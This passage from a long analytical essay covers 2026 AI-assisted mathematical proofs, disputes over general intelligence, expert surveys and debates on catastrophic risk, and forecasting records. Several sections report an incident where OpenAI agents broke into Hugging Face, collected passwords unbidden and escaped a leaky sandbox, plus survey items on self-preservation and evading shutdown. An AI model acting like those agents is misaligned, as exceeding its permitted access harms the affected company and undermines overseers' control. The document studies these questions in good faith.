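The companies have published much less about their methods than about their results. OpenAI said that finding its ten solutions in August would have cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for an earlier model. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that people then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and that the model translated them into Lean.

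For the October release, OpenAI said almost every result came from one agent given one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing, far too little to run the swarms of 10,000 agents that had worked on an earlier problem. But OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems to get 372 results. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total comes to $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is still cheap compared with paying a mathematician for a year's work on a problem. OpenAI released the prompts and a summary of what the model had tried for only ten of the results, so outsiders know little about how it chose its approach.

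Human guidance played a larger part in the Riemann proof. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, says that he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). It would be hard to divide the credit, since nobody can say whether Claude would have found the right setting alone.

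The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of code. That length has some precedent. Anthropic's earlier translation of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean took 13 million lines, and much of any such library consists of background results. But no readable version of the Riemann proof exists. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce one and got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

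### A third of the best-known problems

A single famous result can be misleading, because companies announce their successes and a model may have been lucky with one problem. In August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded that AI was probably speeding up mathematics but that the effect was hard to measure. Submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in under a year, but this does not measure their quality.

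djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, AI systems or people working closely with them had helped to resolve 32 in the previous six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The most in any earlier year was four. Thirty-four years is 68 times as long as six months, so the rate rose at least 68-fold. The ranking may be unfair to earlier decades, since a problem solved in 1995 had less time to collect mentions, but that could hardly explain a difference of this size.

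The count is also evidence against the common criticism that AI results are mostly counterexamples. A computer may be able to disprove a claim about all numbers by trying a great many until it finds one for which the claim fails, whereas a proof needs an argument that covers every case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples.

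### How far the skill extends

The August results alone covered a wide range of mathematics, from group theory and high-dimensional geometry to quantum complexity and the mathematics behind some modern encryption. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model used this trick in solving two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart".

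Sauer's example does not fully support either side. The model took the trick from human papers, as someone who thinks language models only recombine their training text would expect. But Sauer says that mathematicians also have only a few tricks, which they reuse constantly, and that much of their work is recognizing when one fits a distant problem. If this is mere recombination, so is much good mathematics. François Chollet's claim that language models cannot work out a procedure unlike any they have seen is now much harder to defend, at least for models that reason at length.

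Eliezer Yudkowsky sees the Riemann proof as the most alarming result because people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He argues that with earlier results, one could reasonably suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his conclusion that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

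Naming the problem in advance reduces the chance that the result was a fluke. The result also surprised experienced forecasters, who had given only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of the year. According to Williams, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. But the surprise shows only that people underestimated AI's ability at mathematics.

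The best reason for caution is in Yudkowsky's own phrase, "anything you can definitely test". Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of finding a proof on each attempt. If a checker can recognise a correct proof, 3,000 independent attempts give

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

With a checker, a model that produces about three correct proofs in 3,000 attempts will probably succeed, because the checker identifies which attempts are correct. Without one, the correct proofs would be hard to find among the wrong ones. A checker is just as useful in training. Most work has no equivalent, since no program can certify a business plan or a diagnosis. Williams suggests that a model might therefore solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

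The models can succeed without trying arguments at random until a checker accepts one. More than half of OpenAI's October results lacked a complete Lean proof, yet by early October the company had withdrawn three and repaired 14, together under 5% of the total, so the model evidently had a good sense of which of its arguments worked. More errors may turn up, as few people had read the papers by then.

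The failed write-up of the Riemann proof may be the best evidence about how general AI's abilities are. The collaboration that produced the proof could not produce a good explanation of it, and there is no automatic test for a good explanation. Many mathematicians think explaining is the more important half of their work. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), written in April, quotes the geometer Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems alone. Tao has likewise argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", meaning explaining, checking and simplifying. If they are right, AI has become superhuman at the part of mathematics that a computer can test.

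Douglas and colleagues also found that the earlier human work on which the Yang–Mills construction rests "is not properly credited". A reader therefore can't tell from the announcement how much of the thinking was new, though this doesn't make the proof less valid or the achievement small, since all mathematics builds on earlier mathematics. Readers also can't tell how much was new in the Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof, based on a programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

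In November, *Quanta Magazine* reported that AI-assisted searches had broken a record for elliptic curves without answering the main question about them. Elliptic curves are equations such as y² = x³ − 2, for which mathematicians seek solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. This one has the solution x = 3, y = 5, and drawing a tangent to the curve at that point leads to another, x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. Repeating such steps gives infinitely many. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate the rest, apart from a finite few, and this curve has rank 1. Between August and November, the searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians most want to know whether ranks can grow without limit, and the searches did not settle that.

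That limit is real but modest. People took 18 years to raise the record from 28 to 29, and AI helped raise it by three more in a few months. In this field, AI has so far sped up a human method without replacing it.

These results themselves give little reason to worry about misuse. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not break the encryption that protects bank accounts, despite a persistent rumour that it would. Cryptographers and code-breakers could already assume the hypothesis, and knowing that it is true does not make it easier to factor large numbers. In *The Mathocalypse*, a computer scientist's account of the October release, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he expects uses to follow once people understand the ideas. A criminal would benefit more from the model's skill than from the theorems, because a model that can search for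 a proof can also search a program for flaws.

### Whether general intelligence has arrived

The claim that language models already have general intelligence predates the proofs. In February 2026 *Nature* published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", an essay by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, academics from philosophy, computer science and linguistics. They argued that current language models are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard, including Alan Turing's. In one experiment they cite, people who chatted by text with GPT-4.5 and with a human took the model for the human 73% of the time.

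Their definition of general intelligence requires competence in many different fields and enough depth in each. It doesn't require being good at everything, since no person is, or perfect reliability, a body, or a mind that works like a human one. Their argument depends on these exclusions. Given this definition, the essay is persuasive, and the proofs that followed are excellent evidence of depth in one field.

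Critics of the essay, including Gary Marcus, replied that a system can approximate intelligent answers statistically without being generally intelligent. They also thought that Chen and colleagues had set too low a standard for general intelligence. The proofs count against the first objection, because there was no existing answer to the Riemann hypothesis for a model to approximate, but they do not resolve the second. A person who could prove deep theorems but needed someone to redo every report would seem very odd, and Epoch AI's November tests of office work found something close to that pattern in AI models.

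Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun had rejected the claim in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis said that current systems were nowhere near human-level general intelligence and lacked, among other things, the ability to keep learning after training. He gave even odds that such intelligence would arrive by the end of the decade, perhaps after one or two more breakthroughs. He expected programming and mathematics to be easier to automate than natural science because their results can be verified, but he considered it harder to think of a good conjecture than to solve an existing one.

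On that last point, the year's results give his position some support, though they might seem to threaten it more. People had posed every problem in djbinder's ranking, some of them more than a century ago, and Riemann's lasting achievement was posing a question.

LeCun went further and said that language models would never reach human-like intelligence, arguing that language is the easy part. He and Hassabis also disagree with each other, and much of their disagreement is about what "general" should mean. In December 2025 LeCun had said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human minds are highly specialised for the problems people face. Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that no finite system can be the best at every conceivable task, but that a brain or a large network can in principle learn almost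 anything that can be computed.

In July 2026 LeCun had a similar argument with Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, about the difference between problems that someone can solve on paper and tasks in the physical world. This distinction is useful, but it isn't the same as the one between work that a computer can check and work that it can't. Someone can plan a wedding on paper, but a computer can't check the plan, while stacking boxes is a physical task that a camera can easily check. If language models are held back by the lack of a body, they should do well at everything on paper, so their poor results on research reports are evidence against that explanation. The lack of a clear test explains those results better, but it doesn't explain why robots remain so clumsy at tasks that are easy to score, where LeCun's account has the advantage.

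The verdict on general intelligence changes with the standard, even when everyone accepts the same evidence.

| Whose standard | What it requires | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Competence across many fields, with no need for a body or for perfection | Yes, and in their view before the proofs |
| OpenAI | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No, judging by the tests of real work |
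| Hassabis | All the mental abilities people have, including continual learning | No, by his account in January |
| LeCun, who prefers to speak of human-level AI | Understanding the physical world and learning new tasks in it as quickly as people do | No |

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, avoids the term and claims more narrowly that AI has overtaken people in perhaps the most difficult kind of mental work. That is nearly right, if "work" means finding proofs. Yudkowsky's warning does not depend on the term either. It depends on how much of AI research is like mathematics, where a computer can score the results, and how much is like choosing a good question. It is easy to score whether a training method reaches the same accuracy with half the computing power, but harder to score whether the resulting model is safe to release.

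## Surveys and structured debates among experts

The best-known people in the debate over language models hold unusually firm views, so they are a poor guide to what most researchers think. In surveys from 2024 and early 2025, most researchers doubted that existing methods would lead to general intelligence. Researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it have ranged from 0% to 100%. One institute had 22 people debate for eight weeks to find out why their views differed so much, and they still disagreed widely afterward.

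### Doubts about scaling

For a March 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked survey respondents how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield general intelligence. Of the respondents, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", which is the figure sceptics quote most often. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the sample as 475 people, 67% of them academics and 53% of them in North America.

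Probably far fewer than 475 people answered that question. AAAI (2025) let respondents choose which of 17 topics to answer, and only 31% chose the one on robots and other AI with a body. In the chapter on ethics and safety, nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/160, which suggests that about 160 people answered. If a similar number answered on general intelligence, the 76% represents about 120 people who chose the topic because it interested them.

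The question was also only about scaling. Someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect language models to reach general intelligence with a new training method, or expect another kind of AI to reach it soon, as Steven Byrnes does. This makes it hard to tell whether the results of 2026 are evidence against the majority's answer. Reinforcement learning contributed a lot to the models that proved theorems that year. Developers already used it in March 2025, but on a smaller scale, so respondents might disagree about whether its wider use counts as scaling up a current approach or as a new approach.

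The report listed weaknesses of current systems, including poor long-term planning and an inability to keep learning. Planning has since improved a great deal, judging by the length of the tasks that agents now complete. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis still listed continual learning as a gap.

Van der Weij reports in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 77% of survey respondents preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing general intelligence directly. Among those who answered the ethics questions, the most common worry was misinformation, which 75% selected. The survey did not ask for a probability of catastrophe.

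### Estimates of catastrophe

The largest surveys of AI researchers are those that the group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

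The question, like the one-sentence statement on extinction that year, does not specify a cause, so the 5% does not show which danger researchers had in mind. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and also asked about the most likely cause. The models' median answer was 10%, and they gave loss of control as the cause in 88% of cases and malicious use in almost none. Many of their explanations mentioned surveys or experts, so the answers probably reflect what people have written and are poor evidence about the risk. Kauk warns that a chatbot may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

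Small changes in the wording of a survey question can shift experts' forecasts by decades. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median researcher gave an even chance of this by 2047. When it asked about every occupation instead, the median date was about 69 years later, although an occupation is a collection of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this gap as an example of how unreliable such surveys can be.

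Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put nearly the same question about extinction to the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject. Before the speakers began, the median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

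The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts so it can score their answers as events unfold. The median expert on this panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity, could accept that forecast. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two results are compatible, since someone can expect enormous benefits from a technology and still want it to arrive more slowly.

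### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

Such surveys record how much experts disagree but not why. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs that underlie the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and the 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements, including these six.

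| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |

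The low figure in the last row fits the AAAI result, although Field set a high bar by defining AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

Field found the answers formed two clusters. People who expected AI systems to remain tools also tended to think the risks were overstated and an off switch would be enough. People who expected systems to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to want researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. The two groups overlap, since 77% wanted researchers to be concerned and 43% called the risks overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

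Asked about misconceptions, one respondent wrote that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another complained that people wrongly assume all warnings of catastrophe are about language models.

Field's most quoted finding concerns how familiar experts are with ideas from AI safety. One is instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of the term, but in the paper's results 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or very well, while 63% had at most heard of it. The less the experts knew about it, the more likely they were to call catastrophic risks overstated. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought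 we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests, on weak evidence, that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead to familiarity, since people who fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about it. The group of safety researchers apparently had only seven members, since its averages are all multiples of one seventh, and most of them came from the fellowship programme where Field did the study.

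The survey included a small experiment that offers some evidence about which way the causation runs. Each person read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story, and then rated the statements again. Opinions barely changed, and the choice of passage made no clear difference. But five minutes of reading rarely changes people's minds about the future of humanity, so a fair test of Field's explanation would need to be much longer.

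### Eight weeks of debate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which people on opposite sides of the dispute worked together to find out what divided them. The full report was published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the institute had already found that specialists thought AI much more dangerous than superforecasters did. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

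In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. They read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The estimates in the table are medians.

| | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 specialists | 9 superforecasters, 2 specialists |
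| Time spent | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Date when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The concerned group's estimate fell by a fifth, but many participants said the debate was not why they had changed their minds. At the end, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the other group's.

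Misunderstanding was not the main reason for the disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and the sceptics had done the equivalent of two weeks of full-time work. This counts against Field's suggestion, at least for people this diligent.

The institute also tested whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years. It asked them to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates, preferably ones that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Yet the institute expected one of the strongest cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of opponents.

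An example with invented numbers shows why even a good crux achieves so little. Suppose a worried participant thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator will find the dangerous abilities, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 25% if it does and 15% if it doesn't. The participant's current estimate is therefore 20%. A sceptic thinks the chance of the finding is 20%, and would put the risk at 0.4% with it and 0.05% without it, which makes the sceptic's current estimate 0.12%. If the evaluator finds the abilities, the sceptic's estimate more than triples, but the worried participant's estimate also rises, and the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to nearly 25.

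The groups were also unsure about different things. The concerned group mostly wanted to know how well research on controlling AI would go. The questions most likely to change the sceptics' minds were about lethal technologies and AI systems that demonstrably sought power. A researcher quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) described a similar difficulty in defining warning signs for runaway AI progress: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk.

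The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it quite likely that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics expected this danger to be spread over centuries, while the concerned group expected most of it before 2100. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be very hard, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that followed when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in practice.

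The study's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. The concerned participants were recruited through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, so they may have shared assumptions that other worried researchers do not. The study also took place just after the release of GPT-4. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face and gathered passwords that nobody told them to collect. The sceptics had said that this type of real-world evidence would affect their views, though these agents were looking for information about a test and did not try to take power. Repeating the study with the same people would be more useful than another survey.

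### Forecasts compared with results

Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked yet, but many shorter-term ones can. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, checked a range of them in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Someone who expected whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

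| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd, who was more optimistic than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% success on three-hour tasks by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
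| $90 billion in combined yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |

The experts' most embarrassing error is in the last row, where they were off by 28 years on a question in their own field. This error somewhat weakens the AAAI result, because researchers who misjudged the next two years so badly in late 2024 may also have misjudged the limits of their methods a few months later. Todd did no better on this question, giving a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

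The errors are less independent than they appear when listed separately. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, so several were too low when the new trend continued. A forecaster who guessed right about that one trend would look very skilled on several benchmarks.

Forecasts over a single year were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On a test of computer use, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. Forecasters missed by more on Cybench, a test of hacking and therefore relevant to misuse, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

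Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor as well, who expect capability to advance much faster than its effects.

### What the record says about catastrophe

It would be natural to conclude that superforecasters, having been most wrong about AI's progress, are also wrong about its dangers. The institute's figures show why this does not follow directly. If only powerful AI could cause such a catastrophe, the risk is the product of two numbers:

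P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

Concerned group: 20% ≈ 88% × 23%

Sceptics: 0.12% ≈ 90% × 0.13%

Multiplying medians is only approximate, but the groups clearly agreed on the first factor, the probability that powerful AI will arrive by 2100. If Todd's review convinced everyone that this was certain, the concerned group's estimate would rise to 23% and the sceptics' to 0.13%. Almost all of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, which benchmark scores do not measure.

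Speed could still affect the second factor. Many sceptics expected slow change to give people centuries to notice and fix problems. If machines can do in 2026 what researchers expected in 2054, that expectation is a weaker reason for calm. Sceptics should then raise their estimates somewhat, though the scored forecasts give no way to tell by how much.

Waiting for evidence about the catastrophe itself does not help much either. If the concerned group's 20% were spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, the chance of getting through the first ten years safely would be

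0.8^(10/77) ≈ 97%

The sceptics would put the probability of ten years without a catastrophe at almost 100%. Such a period would be only about 3% more likely on their view than on the other side's, so it would provide hardly any evidence for their view. If the catastrophe happened, no one would survive to see that the other side had been right.

People who were right about capabilities have been wrong about much else. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast that is famous for its accuracy. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions held up, including chatbots, written reasoning and agents, but that most of its political and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo had expected a large surge of AI propaganda and models that shifted people's political opinions, and now says that he was mostly wrong about both. These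 were predictions of misuse, much like OpenAI's fears about GPT-2. *AI 2027* later forecast that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but several still compete.

Whether powerful AI leads to catastrophe depends heavily on political questions such as how well society would respond to danger, which was one of the main points on which the institute's two groups differed. Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate for how governments will react to an accident, as they do for benchmark scores.

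A record of predicting how AI systems behave would be more relevant than one of predicting benchmark results. Nardo credits the same forecasters with predicting misalignment through conceptual reasoning, and the agents that accumulated access during the Hugging Face attack are a good example. This supports the worried side's theory and bears directly on the second factor. It does not establish a probability of extinction, because a theory can correctly predict that agents will gather passwords without showing that people would fail to stop a more capable system.

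AI may eventually help with the forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers do not yet know how far this success extends to other types, such as conditional questions. An example is how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The chance of catastrophe given powerful AI is also a conditional question, and neither people nor AI systems have a record of answering it.

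## Why the same systems are read so differently

In the Forecasting Research Institute's debates, each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately, yet eight weeks of discussion hardly narrowed their disagreement. The eight cases are similar in that people mostly accept what happened but disagree about what it means.

| What happened | Read as a route to general intelligence | Read as a tool | What both sides accept |
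|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withheld GPT-2 (2019) | Predicting text had taught it tasks that nobody trained it to do | Propagandists and spammers could use it | It wrote fluently and made childish mistakes |
| OpenAI released GPT-4 (2023) | It was an early, incomplete general intelligence | It was a product that could help criminals, and its maker should answer for its harms | It did much that older models could not, and it made up facts |
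| Researchers tested AI help with biology (2024–2026) | The models had scientific ability that novices failed to use | The danger depends on what a person can do with the advice | Models beat specialists on written tests, but few novices finished the laboratory work |
| Reasoning models failed Apple's puzzles (2025) | The format was at fault, or the limit was temporary | The models match patterns and break down on long problems | They could not reliably write out long solutions |
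| METR's time horizon rose from one hour to 27 (2025–2026) | AI may soon do AI research by itself | Organisations will take decades to absorb a better tool | Models complete longer tasks but still fail at much real work |
| Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Hacking skill came as a by-product of general ability | People will attack more cheaply, mostly through old weaknesses | It built working exploits far better than its predecessor |
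| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (2026) | Agents pursued an aim that nobody gave them | Engineers ran a dangerous test in a leaky sandbox | No person ordered the attack, and containment failed |
| AI systems proved famous theorems (2026) | The skill will spread to anything a computer can test | Mathematicians have a powerful new instrument | The proofs are correct |

The table simplifies the positions. Its third column combines people who fear criminals, people who blame companies and people who think the danger is exaggerated. Many who expect general intelligence also fear misuse.

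The cases differ most in what they show about misuse. OpenAI feared misuse of GPT-2 and found no strong evidence of it, but the company could not have seen what governments were doing. In biology, trials have not resolved how much AI would help an attacker. Hacking is the clearest case of serious harm done with language models, although nobody has measured how much the models added. In the Hugging Face incident, a company suffered a break-in even though nobody had misused anything, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is dangerous only in the hands of bad people. People who call misuse a distraction still have to explain the attacks of autumn 2026.

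### Definitions, forecasts and present facts

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. It paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for basic disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers agreed on everything else. About 40% of these concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts, 11% values and the remaining 4% or so definitions.

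Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether new abilities will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every past breakthrough, while Yampolskiy argues that an existential catastrophe would leave no opportunity to try again.

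The percentages are rough because podcast guests are not typical experts and language models did the sorting. But the Forecasting Research Institute also found that its participants differed mainly in what they expected to happen.

Definitions matter much more in arguments about whether general intelligence has already arrived. The proofs of 2026 did not settle that question, and another theorem would not either. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers did not state about 40% of the definitions their arguments relied on, compared with 5% of the forecasts. Listeners may therefore not notice when two people use the same word for different things.

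Other disputes arise because one person is judging today's systems and another is judging the trend. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) describes both views. In May 2026, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. François Chollet had remarked that AI could not yet do a single job from 2022 from start to finish without supervision. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI would be improving itself by 2028. They could both be right, because Chollet was describing the present and Clark was predicting the future. The same is true of people who cite METR's rising curve and people who cite current agents' failures at office work.

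Gary Marcus's list of GPT-2's mistakes was accurate, but larger models soon stopped making most of them, so the trend was a better guide to what later models could do. Capability trends are less useful for predicting what people will do with a model, including how much they will misuse it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that many people had expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened, while the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers.

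Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares blame the disagreement on the immaturity of the field, which they compare to alchemy. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have accepted that nuclear war could cause a global catastrophe. By contrast, of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for work behind modern AI, two warn about superintelligence and one, LeCun, dismisses the danger. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is a little unfair, because that project set out to build a weapon. But they are right that a mature science would allow better forecasts. Nobody can yet calculate how a new model will behave the way an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand.

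### Blaming the model or the people around it

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's risks arise when someone deploys it, not while a company is developing it. Managers, customers and regulators would then have many chances to prevent harm. The Hugging Face break-in challenges this view, because most of the agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had in effect deployed the agents by running them on a leaky network. But deployment would then begin inside the laboratory, before customers or regulators have any say.

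When several things had to go wrong for an incident to happen, people often blame the one they think someone can fix. If a model gets out through a hole in its sandbox, a security engineer may blame the hole, because an engineer can close it. A safety researcher who expects the next model to find another hole will blame the training instead and want the company to change it.

People who want stronger institutions face the problem that these can take many years to build. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the emergency response team founded after the Morris worm of 1988 started with four part-time workers, and that the wider network of such teams took until about 2005 to develop. The abilities of AI agents change within months, so a system that takes 17 years to build would be of little use against them.

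Professional training also influences which causes people notice. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agent had "not gone rogue" because it had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the agent "definitely rogue" in the sense that it did something its developers clearly had not intended. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, agreed with Woodward that the model had done what it was told.

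The quarrel is partly about the word "rogue", since Hobbhahn was not claiming that the model had developed malicious goals. It is also partly about the facts, and on those Hobbhahn has the better case because OpenAI's instructions ruled out such an attack.

Reactions to Claude Mythos Preview differed in a similar way. *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasted the industry's alarm about a model that finds flaws with a security veteran's opinion that the real problem is fixing them.

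In Field's survey, respondents rated their agreement that we can always turn off misbehaving AIs on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.29, people in industry 2.71 and academics 2.93. The safety researchers knew more about theories of AI risk and less about some standard machine learning concepts. But very few of them took part, and training might not have caused the difference, because people who already fear AI may choose to work on safety.

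Profession also doesn't reliably predict an individual's view. Joshua Saxe, another security specialist, told Scientific American that the type of test OpenAI ran was "totally normal", but he expected people to look back on the break-in as a turning point for AI safety.

### Proof of harm or proof of safety

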